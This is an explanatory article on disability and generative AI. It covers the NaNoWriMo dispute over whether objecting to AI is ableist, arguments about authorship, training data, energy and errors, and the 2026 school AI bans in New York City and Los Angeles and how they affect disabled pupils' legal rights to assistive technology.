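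Disabled people were also often missing from the data and the testing. One data scientist's team could not make out some speech recordings. A colleague thought they probably came from people with speech disabilities, and the team left them out of the analysis. Excluding such recordings can keep a company from noticing that its product does not work for those users. Another participant's team aimed for 10% of the people in its user research to be disabled, or two in a typical group of 20. A company approval process meant to protect employees who use assistive technology delayed a study of them for so long that the team had moved on before it could start.

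Money was the most persistent obstacle. When a problem involved a device, an app and a model, each team could say that another should pay to fix it, and one manager compared this to a "hot potato". A research manager with more than ten years at the company wanted teams to include disabled users in the original budget, instead of expecting someone else to "pick up the tab". The manager whose expert had disappeared unofficially took on the work herself, and spent about six months reminding colleagues about accessibility before the company found money for it.

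## Is it ableist to object to the use of AI?

Some objections to AI are ableist, but many are not, because people object for different reasons. The question became widely known through a dispute at National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo), an American non-profit that challenged people to write 50,000 words of a novel every November.

### The National Novel Writing Month dispute

In 2023 NaNoWriMo told participants that they were welcome to use AI to help them write, though having ChatGPT write the whole novel would defeat the purpose. Its next statement, which spread on social media over the first weekend of September 2024, was much more combative. The organisation still neither supported nor condemned AI, but it now linked outright condemnation to prejudice. It argued that some writers cannot afford to pay a person for feedback, and that some brains "require outside help or accommodations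 to achieve certain goals".

Two wordings of the key sentence in NaNoWriMo's statement circulated. In the version quoted by 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is ‘Classist and Ableist’*, categorical condemnation of AI "has classist and ableist undertones". In the version quoted by File 770, a science fiction news site, to condemn AI categorically "would be to ignore classist and ableist issues". The first wording accuses critics of making an argument with ableist undertones, while the second invites them to consider an issue they have ignored.

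Most writers took NaNoWriMo's statement as an accusation. The Week's *A national writers nonprofit is the latest front in the war* reported four resignations from the organisation's writers' board, including those of the novelists Daniel José Older and Cass Morris. The writing software company Ellipsus withdrew its sponsorship. Critics also noticed that another sponsor, ProWritingAid, had added generative AI to its editing software. Older accused NaNoWriMo of using the language of injustice as a "shield" for a business decision, and the essayist Roxane Gay, quoted in Literary Hub's *NaNoWriMo defends writing with AI and pisses off the whole internet* (2024), told it to "just say you wanted the money". The sponsorship is a fair reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that ProWritingAid asked for the statement, and the argument could be right even if the company did.

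Disabled writers were among the angriest critics. C. L. Polk, a fantasy novelist who identifies as disabled, understood NaNoWriMo to mean that disabled people "don't have what it takes to create art". Emily Harstone, whose learning disabilities affect her handwriting, spelling and grammar, gave a longer reply in Authors Publish's *On AI and Accessibility* (2024). She has relied on spell-checkers throughout her career and considers them quite different from generative AI. As far as she could tell, NaNoWriMo had not consulted disabled people. She accepted that some disabled people favour AI, but few of those she had talked to did.

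Harstone was most alarmed by how other authors reacted to the statement, which was meant to protect disabled writers but gave some people an excuse to dismiss them. Disabled writers had been asking for more tolerance of spelling and grammar mistakes. Some authors now treated the defence of AI as the next step in that campaign and concluded that writers should defend spelling and grammar standards more strictly than ever.

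NaNoWriMo added a paragraph acknowledging that "bad actors" in AI were harming writers. After several more amendments it declared "a position of neutrality", according to Publishers Weekly's *NaNoWriMo Nonprofit Shutters* (2025), and in spring 2025 it announced its closure. Ad Astra Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, written for a school of science fiction writing, blames the AI statement for destroying it. The publishing analyst Jane Friedman gives a more convincing account in *NaNoWriMo Shutting Down*. She reports that the organisation had run a deficit in four of the previous six years and that its staff had mishandled a child endangerment complaint in 2023. NaNoWriMo was already in serious trouble when the AI statement lost it goodwill it badly needed.

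### Four claims and the evidence each needs

People who call objections to AI ableist may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Blanket condemnation overlooks people who rely on AI | Disabled people who would lose something important without it, and critics who make no allowance for them |
| Norms that prize unaided effort or fluent prose devalue disabled ways of working | A norm that counts against disabled people and that the work does not need |
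| A particular objector is moved by contempt | What that person has said and done |
| Every objection to AI is ableist | A fault that all the objections share, whatever their reasons |

#### Overlooking people who rely on AI

There is good evidence that blanket condemnation of AI use overlooks disabled people who use it for access. For *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups with 20 disabled people in the United States. One participant, Amy, used AI to transcribe her Zoom classes because her school did not provide transcription, and thought she might otherwise have had to retake the course. Another, Fran, generally distrusts AI but calls it "a means to an end" in a fundamentally inaccessible world.

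Anyone who says that nobody should ever use AI is telling Amy to risk failing her course. Most people who say this have probably never thought about someone in her position, and many would make an exception for captions if asked. But a critic can consider her position and still oppose AI because they think the school should have paid for a captioner, though they may be asking too much of her.

#### Norms of effort and fluency

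There is also evidence for the claim about norms. Lex, another focus group participant, had a professor who yelled about an email that seemed unprofessional, and now has ChatGPT rewrite messages to avoid getting into trouble. Harstone paraphrases a commenter as insisting that writers, disabled or not, must now use correct grammar or be taken for bots. She found this absurd, since bots usually get grammar right.

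In *Plot Twist*, Webb-Davies applies the social model of disability to such cases. On this view, the conventions of good writing are part of the environment, and people whose minds do not fit them are disabled by the mismatch. This is persuasive for Lex's email, where polish made no difference to what the professor needed to know, but less so for a contract or medicine instructions, where a badly written sentence can mislead someone.

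People can reject these norms without defending AI. Harstone wants less gatekeeping over spelling and no generative AI, and critics of masking would prefer that Lex's professor accept blunt emails.

#### Contempt

Showing that a particular objector feels contempt requires evidence about that person. Such evidence would include mocking a user they knew to be disabled, or sneering at dictation software as well as chatbots. *Cognitive Wheelchairs*, an essay on the blog inspiredabstractions, refers to such people when it compares shaming a user with ADHD to kicking away a patient's crutch. But the essay attributes "virtue signal[ing]" to anti-AI commentators in general, most of whom cannot know which strangers online are disabled.

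The description does not fit Mignon Fogarty either, who writes as Grammar Girl and left the NaNoWriMo board. She is not categorically opposed to AI and did not object to letting writers use it, but Friedman quotes her as saying that people have legitimate reasons for opposing it "that have nothing to do with being classist or ableist".

#### Every objection

Not every objection to AI use is ableist. A novelist might object that a company trained its model on her books without asking or paying her. She would have the same complaint if no disabled person had ever used the model, and she makes no assumption about how people ought to write.

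Amy's experience shows that a total ban would have a drawback, which the novelist ought to consider before demanding one, but it does not make the novelist's complaint ableist. The unfairness of Lex's professor does not make it ableist either. That unfairness undermines objections based on effort or polish, and the novelist appeals to neither.

The remaining argument is that any objection would take tools away from disabled people if enough people acted on it. The test from *Alexander v. Choate*, whether disabled people still have meaningful access, also helps here. Disabled readers can keep their image descriptions if the novelist wants a licence fee, but if she wants governments to shut the models down, she should explain what those readers would use instead.

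### Effort, authenticity and cheating

People accepted help with writing long before chatbots existed. Whether a kind of help seems fair usually depends on what the helper contributes.

| Help | Who supplies the ideas | Who chooses the words |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation software | The author | The author |
| A scribe | The author | The author |
| An editor | Mostly the author | The author, with the editor's changes |
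| A ghostwriter | The author and the ghostwriter | Mostly the ghostwriter |

A chatbot can transcribe a person's dictation or compose the text for them, and may do both in one afternoon. The University of York guidance distinguishes between these two uses. An objection that makes sense when someone uses a chatbot as a ghostwriter may therefore be unreasonable when they use it as a scribe.

The Ad Astra Institute tells people who find art intimidating to "put in the time and effort" themselves. Effort is a poor standard for judging a finished piece of writing. A novelist with arthritis who dictates a book spends less effort than they would typing it in pain, and nobody thinks the book is worse. If effort were what counted, a person with brain fog who spends all day turning a chatbot's outline into two pages would deserve more credit than a healthy writer who writes two pages unaided in half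 an hour. Effort does matter when it is the point of the activity. This was arguably true of NaNoWriMo's challenge, since its only real prize was having written a novel in a month.

The blog essay's wheelchair comparison works the same way. It doesn't matter how a student gets to the library, so a wheelchair gives no unfair advantage there. A running race is about how the competitors move, and organisers hold separate wheelchair events. AI help with a covering email is like the trip to the library, while AI help in a short story competition may be more like the race. The comparison also doesn't address the complaint about training data, because making a wheelchair doesn't involve using other people's novels.

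The essay's list of works cited includes a request to Google's Gemini to explain how language models are like a wheelchair for people with this form of ADHD. The writer disclosed this, and using a chatbot doesn't make the comparison any worse. But a reader can't tell whether the writer already had the idea and wanted help expressing it, or got the argument from Gemini.

Objections from authenticity are mostly about that uncertainty. Lamb, Brown and Grossman (2025), in *Precarity and Solidarity*, asked professional fiction writers about AI in May 2024 and analysed the answers of those who were both queer and disabled. Many of these writers valued fiction because a person had deliberately chosen what to communicate, a quality they called "soul". One said they would not buy "a machine that would eat my ice cream for me". In this sense, a novel that someone spells out with eye movements has as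 much soul as one that someone types, so the objection does not demand able-bodied effort.

Some users find that AI helps them express themselves. Reitz (2026) describes crying on reading AI-assisted text because it put into words something he had carried for years without being able to say it. He compares hidden AI authorship to a hidden ghostwriter and thinks disclosure is the answer. Disclosure deals well with deception but not with cheating, because a student who openly hands in a ghostwritten essay still hasn't shown that they can write one.

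Disclosure can also be risky for a disabled writer. Harstone pointed out that many publications ban AI writing without defining the term, and worried that just using ProWritingAid could break such a ban. An editor with hundreds of submissions may reject everything that mentions AI, including a story that the author dictated and software punctuated.

### Mediated authorship

Daniel Morgan, a researcher and law student at the University of Wolverhampton, has made the most careful attempt to say which kinds of help still leave a person the author. *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind* (Morgan, 2026) defines "mediated authorship" as an arrangement in which the student does the thinking, judgement and argument, and the tool helps put them into writing. The academic version of the case, *Reasonable adjustments for neurodivergent students in higher education* (Morgan, 2026),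 concludes that British universities may have to allow this as a reasonable adjustment when a student's difficulty lies in written expression rather than reasoning.

Some disabled students already follow such a rule. Trevs Magazine's *Assistive, not generative* (2026) discloses that its writer used AI on the article itself but refuses to hand over "thinking, interpretation, or argument".

The rule is harder to apply than to state, because wording and thought are difficult to separate. Imagine a dyslexic student who types "only 12 ppl so dont trust the avrage much" into a chatbot and asks for help with the writing. It might return any of these:

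- "There were only 12 people, so I don't trust the average much."
- "Because the sample was so small, the average is uncertain."
- "With only 12 participants, the confidence interval is wide and the finding may not generalise."

The version about 12 people corrects the spelling. The version about a small sample is more formal but expresses a thought the student already had. The version about confidence intervals adds two ideas that were not in the note, and one may be false, since the width of a confidence interval also depends on how much the measurements vary. Students who understand this could accept or correct the sentence, but others would get credit for knowledge they lack after asking only for help with the writing.

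Morgan's examples of acceptable help include organising ideas, checking terminology and testing reasoning. Checking terminology might introduce "confidence interval" into the essay, and testing reasoning can mean finding a flaw the student missed. Students also get this sort of help from tutors and friends, and nobody concludes that the friend wrote the essay, although a friend is not usually available to help with every sentence.

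The University of Oxford guidance on assistive software classifies programs by the function a student uses rather than by product. This sensibly avoids banning a word processor because it contains a chatbot. It helps less when a chatbot corrects a student's spelling and adds an argument in the same reply.

Mediated authorship is a real and defensible way of working, but nobody can confirm from the finished text that a student worked this way. A teacher could look at the student's notes, or ask the student what a confidence interval is. Those checks also place demands on disabled students, as universities' misconduct procedures show.

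### Objections that do not depend on the user's ability

#### Training data

Developers have trained language models on copyrighted fiction, including a collection of pirated books called Books3. Jonathan Franzen, John Grisham and other novelists sued OpenAI over this in 2023. The queer and disabled writers in the study by Lamb and colleagues sided with the plaintiffs in such lawsuits and regarded the training as plagiarism.

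A disabled user can reply that they need the tool. That need may justify using it, but it does not refute the novelists' objection, just as a patient's need for a medicine does not refute a complaint about the wages of the people who make it. Licensing would largely satisfy both sides, since the user would keep the tool and the authors would get paid.

Critics sometimes avoid the conflict by dividing AI into bad generators and good assistive tools, but assistive tools can raise the same objection about training data. The Ad Astra Institute policy says that speech-to-text programs and similar aids "don't steal from creators". Yet OpenAI collected the recordings used to train its Whisper speech recogniser from the web, so anyone who thinks that training always requires permission has to object to many captions as well. Most critics of AI don't, which suggests that they also consider what the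 tool does and whom it replaces.

#### Lost work

AI-generated text and pictures compete with the writers and artists whose work made them possible, some of whom are disabled. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that a quarter of participating artists were disabled. It suggests that art may be a more accessible career than most because artists often work outside salaried, in-person jobs. One disabled writer, who struggled to find other work, told Lamb and colleagues that this was partly why they wanted to write for a living.

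In a study by Lamb and colleagues, the 54 writers who were both queer and disabled earned a median of $695.50 from writing, compared with $3,000 for the other 75 in the analysis, and they expected significantly more harm from AI. These figures don't measure AI's effect on income, because the writers were already struggling before it arrived. The study also recruited mainly through writers' online groups and the social network Bluesky, where opponents of AI may be more common. One well-documented effect of AI is that the magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions for a time in 2023 because AI-generated stories had flooded it, which shut out all human writers.

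The objection that AI takes people's work is much stronger against some users than others. A publisher that generates a cover with AI has probably taken a commission from an illustrator. A dyslexic writer who can't afford an editor takes no work from one by asking a chatbot for feedback.

#### Energy

Google estimated in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. For someone who sends 50 such prompts a day, the total is:

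50 × 0.24 × 365 = 4,380 watt-hours, or about 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year

A two-kilowatt electric heater uses that much in about two hours and ten minutes. At this rate, asking a disabled person to give up a text chatbot would be asking for a large sacrifice that does almost nothing for the climate.

This sum excludes the electricity used to train the model, manufacture the chips and run the user's own phone, and it doesn't count water. The figure of 0.24 watt-hours is also a median, so half of all prompts use more, and long documents, video and AI agents that work for hours could use far more. If this person's prompts averaged ten times the median, the yearly total would be 44 kilowatt-hours, or what the heater uses in 22 hours.

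If a billion people had the same habit, they would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, the output of a 500-megawatt power station running continuously. Energy use is therefore a reasonable objection to raise with companies and governments, which decide how many data centres to build and how to power them, but a poor reason to criticise a blind person for using AI to read a letter aloud.

#### Error

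Disabled people have more reason than most to object to AI's mistakes. For *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled AI users in 2025. Among respondents who used image descriptions, roughly 19% of disabled people (91) and 9% of non-disabled people (15) described harm from a mistake. For captions, the figures were about 16% and 6%. One person asked how to use a tube of skin medication, and the app's answer was to chew four tablets twice a day.

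It matters who bears the risk. If a recruiter's software misreads an applicant's CV, the applicant suffers for someone else's choice. But when a blind adult uses an app knowing that it makes mistakes, the risk is mostly theirs to take. Someone who tells that adult to stop for their own good, without asking how they check the answers or what else is available, is treating them as less able to judge their own interests. That is a more plausible case of ableism than anything in the argument about training data.

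### What disabled critics argue

Disabled critics argue, for several reasons, that defending AI in disabled people's name is itself ableist.

Some critics argue that defending AI use on the grounds of disability presumes incompetence. *Accessibility or Exploitation?*, an unsigned essay from Art Crime Archive, contrasts this defence with "presuming competence", the principle in disability advocacy that people should start by assuming a disabled person can do what others do. In the essay's view, saying that disabled people need an image generator to make art repeats the old assumption that they could not manage without one. The essay lists artists who worked without AI, including Frida Kahlo, who painted from her bed; Beethoven, who composed after losing his hearing; and Sally Gardner, a dyslexic novelist.

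That is a fair criticism of anyone who generalizes about disabled people, but it doesn't follow that no individual needs the help. We can't tell from Beethoven's late quartets whether a person with chronic fatigue can finish a short story, and saying that some people need ramps doesn't insult everyone who can climb stairs. The essay also quotes a disabled writer, Daniella Ryan, who says that people who truly want to make art "find a way". Some people find that encouraging, while others hear the norm of unaided effort again, this time from another disabled person.

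Critics also object to the use of disability to deflect criticism of AI. They notice that people who never showed any interest in accessibility bring it up when someone attacks AI. Ashley Shew, the critic of technoableism, uses the word "cripwash" for appeals to disability-friendly uses that distract from a technology's harms. A respondent to a Euan's Guide survey, reported in *AI is transforming the way we live, work, and access information*, complained that people who call opposition ableist are "using disability to shut down the conversation". The accusation of ableism is effective because few people want to argue with it. But an insincere speaker can still point to a real need, so the sensible response is to ask which disabled people use the tool and for what.

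Another complaint is that the defence counts disabled people only as users, leaving out disabled artists who lose commissions and disabled people who have considered AI and refused it. Of the 54 queer and disabled writers, only three said they had ever used generative AI. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* notes that the strongest critics of AI may not volunteer for studies of its use, so researchers may hear too little from them.

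It also leaves out people affected by AI's infrastructure. In *Disability Concerns for Our Collective Futures*, Shew says that when a reporter asked about her greatest worry, she named the environmental impact of language models, including their water use and the strain on local power grids. She argues that disabled people will suffer first and most from climate change and scarce resources, because emergency planners often fail to plan for their survival. For example, a ventilator user near a data centre has more to fear from an unreliable electricity supply than their neighbours do. Shew does not oppose all AI, and uses automatic captions herself.

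Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper (2026), in *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, go further and invite readers to refuse AI. They object that private companies make the decisions with little involvement from the communities they claim to serve. That criticism is well founded, but people such as Amy are clear evidence against their description of AI's supposed benefits as "not actually benefitting anyone".

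### What disabled users argue

Disabled users' central argument is that they would lose more by giving up AI than their critics would. A non-disabled person who boycotts chatbots loses some convenience, while Nicole, a blind designer in the focus groups, would lose the ability to produce visual prototypes, a task that had been an obstacle for years. Johnson and colleagues suggest that Sophia, who refuses AI partly because of its energy and water use, has other means of access that not everybody has.

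Many users share the critics' worries. Lex is wary of how companies train AI and of its environmental harm, but says of the tools, "I do need them at this point". None of the 20 participants trusted the tools unconditionally. Using AI doesn't mean that they endorse the companies or need someone to explain the ethical problems to them. They resent being blamed for the industry's conduct when schools, employers and website owners created the need for it.

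They also value not having to depend on people. Ethan, who uses an unusual-looking device, says he has to train new helpers in how to be with him because they can get nervous or upset, while AI doesn't react to the device. In *The case for an accessibility designer vibe coding*, the accessibility designer Eric Bailey writes that disabled people who met a barrier in a program could once do little but file a support ticket and hope, but that some now have AI write the fix. He sees this as part of a long history of disabled people relying on their own ingenuity, though he worries about the inaccessible code that AI produces elsewhere.

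Finally, users see a double standard between visible and invisible disabilities. Oldham (2026), in *Disability, assistive technology and integrity double standards*, points out that nobody would investigate a student for wearing a hearing aid, yet universities investigate students for using writing aids that official disability assessors recommended. The comparison is strongest for software that helps with spelling or reads text aloud, and it weakens as the software takes over more of the composition, for the same reasons that mediated authorship is hard to define.

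#### What the surveys show

Neither side can claim to speak for disabled people as a whole. In the 2024 survey by Euan's Guide, a British charity that publishes disabled access reviews, 67% of respondents had concerns about AI's growing role and 33% had no fears. Only 9% actively used it, and 63% knew nothing about it or had only heard of it in passing. Taheri and colleagues, however, describe disabled people as early and intensive users of language models. Both can be true if a small group uses the models heavily, though far more people probably use AI now than in 2024.

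A newer poll of 1,032 disabled adults in the UK found similarly mixed views. According to THIIS's *Business Disability Forum poll finds that disabled people are key*, 38% thought AI could help disabled people by improving communication, 20% did not think AI products could help, and 18% did not know. The answers were broadly in line with those of UK adults overall.

Among AI users in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, disabled respondents were slightly less likely than others to use it for notes and writing (58% against 64%) but much more likely to use it for image descriptions (44% against 26%). The public argument has concentrated on novels and essays, where disabled people's use of AI differs least from other people's. A disabled person might still need writing help more than a non-disabled person who uses it just as often, but the survey cannot show that.

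None of these published results shows how many disabled people think it is ableist to object to AI. Harstone's impression that AI's defenders are a small minority comes from her conversations, mostly in the writing world, and the focus groups with 20 people give a very different impression.

### Should disabled people be exempt?

An obvious compromise is to keep a rule against AI but exempt disabled people. A short story magazine, for example, could refuse AI-assisted work except from writers who need the assistance because of a disability. This would address the complaint that blanket rules don't account for disabled people, while letting the magazine keep refusing the many generated stories it receives.

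An exemption makes sense when the objection is about fairness or effort, since the disabled writer's circumstances are different. It fits other objections less well. If using a model wrongs the novelists whose books it was trained on, it does so whether or not the user is disabled. A magazine could still decide that a disabled writer's need outweighs that wrong, but it should then say so and acknowledge that the wrong remains.

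The main objection to exemptions is that people have to disclose a disability to get one, and many don't want to. The Mozilla Foundation cites a *Harvard Business Review* report that 76% of disabled employees had not disclosed their disability at work. Using an exemption may also reveal the disability to colleagues, once they notice that one person has a tool nobody else is allowed to use.

People may also have to prove their disability. Jisc's *Should we be training disabled students how to use Generative AI effectively?* (2025) mentions long waiting lists for ADHD and autism diagnoses, so a person can need help for years before they have a document proving it. The paperwork is hardest for people who struggle with planning and fatigue, and they may want AI for exactly this kind of task. Axson's *When does assistive technology become prohibitive technology?* describes the administration that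 disabled students at the University of Sussex have to do and the mental effort it takes. Students may not get full support even after it is formally approved. Times Higher Education's *GenAI's personalised learning could be a gamechanger* reports that only 34% of disabled students in the UK had received support that their university had agreed to and fully put in place.

Dropping the requirement for proof would spare people this, but then anyone could claim the exemption. The magazine's editors could not tell a disabled writer from someone generating stories in bulk, and would probably doubt everyone who claimed it. Harstone's experience suggests that disabled writers would bear much of that suspicion.

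A better rule would permit particular kinds of help for everyone. The magazine could allow dictation, captions, text-to-speech and spelling correction without asking why anybody wanted them, and refuse only passages that a model composed. Most disabled writers would then have nothing to disclose. Some would still need an exemption, such as a person with aphasia who uses software to build whole sentences from a few words. The magazine could offer this privately and take the writer's word for it, as it already does when a contributor says that a story is their own.

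## What happens to disabled pupils when schools ban AI?

When an American school bans AI, disabled pupils keep a legal right to the assistive technology they need. That right is strongest for a pupil whose written education plan already includes the tool. A pupil without a plan can lose the same tool without anyone noticing. This difference became more important in September 2026, when New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the country, restricted generative AI on the same day.

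### The two moratoriums

New York City has banned "student-facing" generative AI, meaning software that pupils use themselves, for the 2026–27 school year from its classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high-school pupils may use one of five approved programs for short periods. The city describes these as pilots for general education classes, which seems to leave out pupils taught in separate special education classes.

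The city is also switching off the generative features of roughly 38 educational products on school devices, and will drop any product whose AI it cannot switch off. The affected products include Amira Learning, a literacy program (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

Los Angeles blocked generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets for pupils of every age, an estimated 378,000. Dale explains in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that filtering software stops a school laptop from opening any website or app classed as an AI tool. The filter also works on a pupil's own computer if they sign in with a school account, but the district otherwise has no rule about personal devices. Until this year, pupils aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools after lessons on responsible use, according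 to K-12 Dive.

Senior administrators in Los Angeles imposed the block without a school board vote, and some board members learned of it in a public meeting. Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that the administrators acted in the spirit of the board's earlier limits on screen time. According to LAist, those limits exempt device use that a disabled pupil's education plan requires. The administrators may intend the same exemption to apply to AI, but none of the reports on the block mentions one. New York City published an exemption for assistive technology with its policy.

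### Why parents and teachers wanted a ban

Many campaigners first objected to screens more broadly. Los Angeles parents complained to the school board that children were playing video games and watching social media in class. Some also reported that an AI app had produced sexualised pictures when fourth graders used it to draw Pippi Longstocking, a children's book heroine, according to The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026). These parents formed Schools Beyond Screens, which later pressed for an AI moratorium.

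Others argue that nobody has shown the technology to be safe or to improve learning. That is a reasonable summary of the evidence, which is also weak for disabled pupils. In New York, a coalition of teachers, parents and students wants the city to extend its restrictions to high schools. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the coalition, fears for teenagers' mental health because even adults use chatbots as free therapy. Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave a more traditional reason, that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own".

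Sandra Martinez Roe, a Los Angeles parent, told Education Week (2026) that the district should spend its software money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants instead. Disabled pupils would probably benefit more than most from that change, but if the district cancels the software and hires nobody, they will lose the software without getting extra help from staff.

Few of these arguments are about captions or reading aids, and supporters of the New York policy, including the state legislator Robert Carroll, welcomed exceptions for disabled children. Critics worry more about what a sweeping rule removes by accident. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's public schools, told Axios (*AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026) that technology has many benefits for pupils with special needs and that schools "shouldn't throw that out".

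### What federal law guarantees

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) entitles children who qualify for special education to a free education appropriate to their needs. A team of school staff and parents, sometimes joined by the pupil, writes each child's individualized education program (IEP). In 2022–23, 7.5 million pupils, or 15% of those in public schools, received special education under the Act.

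Whenever the team writes, reviews or revises the plan, which it must do at least once a year, it must consider whether the child needs assistive technology. If the child needs a device to receive an appropriate education, the district must supply it at no cost to the parents. *Students with Disabilities* (2025) sets out these duties. It is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

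Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act also protects disabled pupils who don't receive special education. Unlike IDEA, it does not explicitly require schools to consider assistive technology, but federal officials told the GAO that pupils are entitled to it if they need it for equal access. But staff in five of the eight districts the GAO visited said they provided such technology less often under 504 plans than under IEPs.

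A district cannot cancel these rights with an AI policy, because federal law outranks local rules. New York City Public Schools acknowledges in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that it must provide technology required by a plan "regardless of our AI or screen time policies". The Los Angeles district has the same duty, whether or not it has announced an exemption, and a state legislature could not remove that duty.

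The right covers what a child needs, which may not be the product the family prefers, so a district can offer a tool without generative AI if that tool meets the need. Even when a chatbot counts as assistive technology, the team still has to agree that the child needs it.

Many pupils' plans probably list no such device. Los Angeles supplies more than 3,000 pupils with equipment such as text-to-speech iPads through its assistive technology programme, according to LAist. If the district matched the national share of 15%, about 57,000 of its 378,000 pupils would have an IEP, and the programme would reach roughly one in 19 of them. Some of the rest may need no technology, but others may rely on features built into an ordinary school laptop, and the filter could block those features without anyone checking the pupils' plans.

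### The wording of the exemptions

Lawmakers and districts describe the protected pupils and tools differently. The table includes some rules on screens, because a pupil who isn't allowed to use a laptop can't use the assistive software on it.

| Rule | Status | What it exempts |
|---|---|---|
| New York City AI policy | In force for 2026–27 | Assistive technology in an IEP or 504 plan, and "other necessary tools" for disabled pupils |
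| Los Angeles AI block | In force for 2026–27 | No exemption announced |
| Los Angeles screen-time policy | In force since August 2026 | Device use that an IEP or 504 plan requires |
| New York State bill S10133 | Introduced in April 2026 | "Diagnostic purposes or explicit instruction interventions for students with disabilities" |
| Alabama and Tennessee screen laws | Enacted | Pupils with disability plans |

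New York City has published two versions of its exemption. In the mayor's announcement, exceptions "will be granted", which suggests that a family has to apply. According to the school system's page, the policy "does not apply" to assistive technology provided through a plan. The second version is better for families because they don't have to request anything if the tool is already in the plan.

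The promise of "other necessary tools" is broader because it doesn't depend on a plan. The school system says these include tools a pupil needs to "meaningfully access instruction", which is close to the Supreme Court's test in *Alexander v. Choate*. But the page doesn't explain who decides what is necessary for a pupil without a plan, or how a parent can challenge the decision.

#### A state bill that protects lessons but not access

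The state bill would be much harder on disabled pupils. *An Act to amend the education law* (2026), introduced in the New York State Senate by Senator Robert Jackson, would ban AI from classrooms before ninth grade. It defines AI as "any machine-based system that makes decisions based on algorithms", machine learning or data-driven modelling. Taken literally, that definition includes a spell-checker and the word prediction on a device that speaks for a child.

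The bill's exemption would allow software that tests a child for dyslexia or teaches letter sounds step by step. It does not mention software that reads a textbook aloud, captions a lesson or speaks for a pupil, so it is unclear whether schools could use these tools to give disabled pupils access to the same lessons as everyone else. Federal law would still protect any tool that a pupil's plan requires. The state education commissioner would also have to issue guidance on permitted uses, which could fix part of the problem, but adding the words "assistive technology" to the bill would be simpler.

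Unlike the city's main exemption, the bill refers to "students with disabilities" without requiring a plan, so a pupil still waiting for one might qualify. The bill was referred to the Senate's education committee and will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's two-year term ends in December 2026. Carroll has introduced similar legislation in the Assembly, the legislature's other house.

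#### Laws already passed

Klein cites a count of seven states that have enacted laws this year on school devices and digital tools. Utah's law limits screen time and bars schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about pupils' learning. Its AI provision restricts how schools assess and make decisions about pupils, so it doesn't take reading aids away from anyone.

*Amid School Techlash, Accessibility Advocates Worry About Exclusion* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that Alabama and Tennessee fully exempt pupils with disability plans from their screen restrictions. A blanket exemption is easier to apply than one limited to the devices listed in a plan, because a teacher needs to know only that the pupil has a plan. But it doesn't cover disabled pupils without one.

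### One pupil's exemption

Suppose a dyslexic boy in sixth grade in New York City uses a program that reads his science textbook aloud and rewrites difficult paragraphs in plainer English. The rewriting clearly uses generative AI. The reading aloud is harder to classify, because the city's definition includes software that creates new audio, but computers could read text aloud long before generative AI existed.

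The boy's IEP team, which includes his parents, decides which of these functions he needs. The city's exemption depends on the plan and his individual needs, so he doesn't also have to provide a doctor's certificate. If the plan lists both functions, he should keep both, but if it lists only "text-to-speech", the district can switch off the rewriting and still follow the plan. The team may have written the plan before the moratorium, when it had no reason to list a feature that every pupil had.

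Staff in half of the districts the GAO visited deliberately describe assistive technology in general terms in pupils' plans, so that they can substitute another device when the usual one breaks. Under an AI ban, the same wording could let a district substitute a weaker tool. The boy's parents can ask the team to revise the plan, and their case would be stronger if they could show how much of a chapter he understands with and without the rewriting.

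#### Does the tool still work?

After the plan is changed, the district still has to restore the software. If it switched off the program's AI features for everyone, it has to switch them back on for one boy, which the product may not allow. If it dropped the product, it must buy him a copy or find an equivalent. Any tool must also pass the city's privacy and security review before a pupil uses it. Critics told Klein that the city had given too little detail, so parents may struggle to find out which of the 38 or so products have changed.

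Districts also depend on software companies' decisions. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that turning off generative AI for an entire district is very difficult and maybe impossible. According to Yu (2026), in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*, Google announced in November that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. Los Angeles is reviewing the announcement. A district that refuses would take Google search away from everyone, including disabled pupils who are exempt from its AI ban.

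Delays in supplying assistive technology were common before schools began banning AI. One pupil who could not speak went without a communication device for about two months because the school had collected it before the summer and did not return it promptly. In another district, a pupil with a sensory processing difficulty waited several weeks for an occupational therapist to work out which equipment would help. Staff told the GAO that pupils can regress during long gaps, and that some become so frustrated that they throw their tablets. Waiting a month for an exemption from an AI ban could do similar harm.

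#### Does the teacher know?

The boy may have five or six teachers, and each of them needs to know that the ban doesn't apply to him. Lindsay Jones, who runs CAST, a non-profit that works on assistive technology, told Mollenkamp that teachers without clear guidance might restrict a tool out of caution, even when a pupil's plan requires it. Substitute teachers are a particular risk. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, said that when a substitute hasn't read her son's 504 plan for anxiety and nobody is there to calm him, he needs his phone to call her and do a breathing exercise together.

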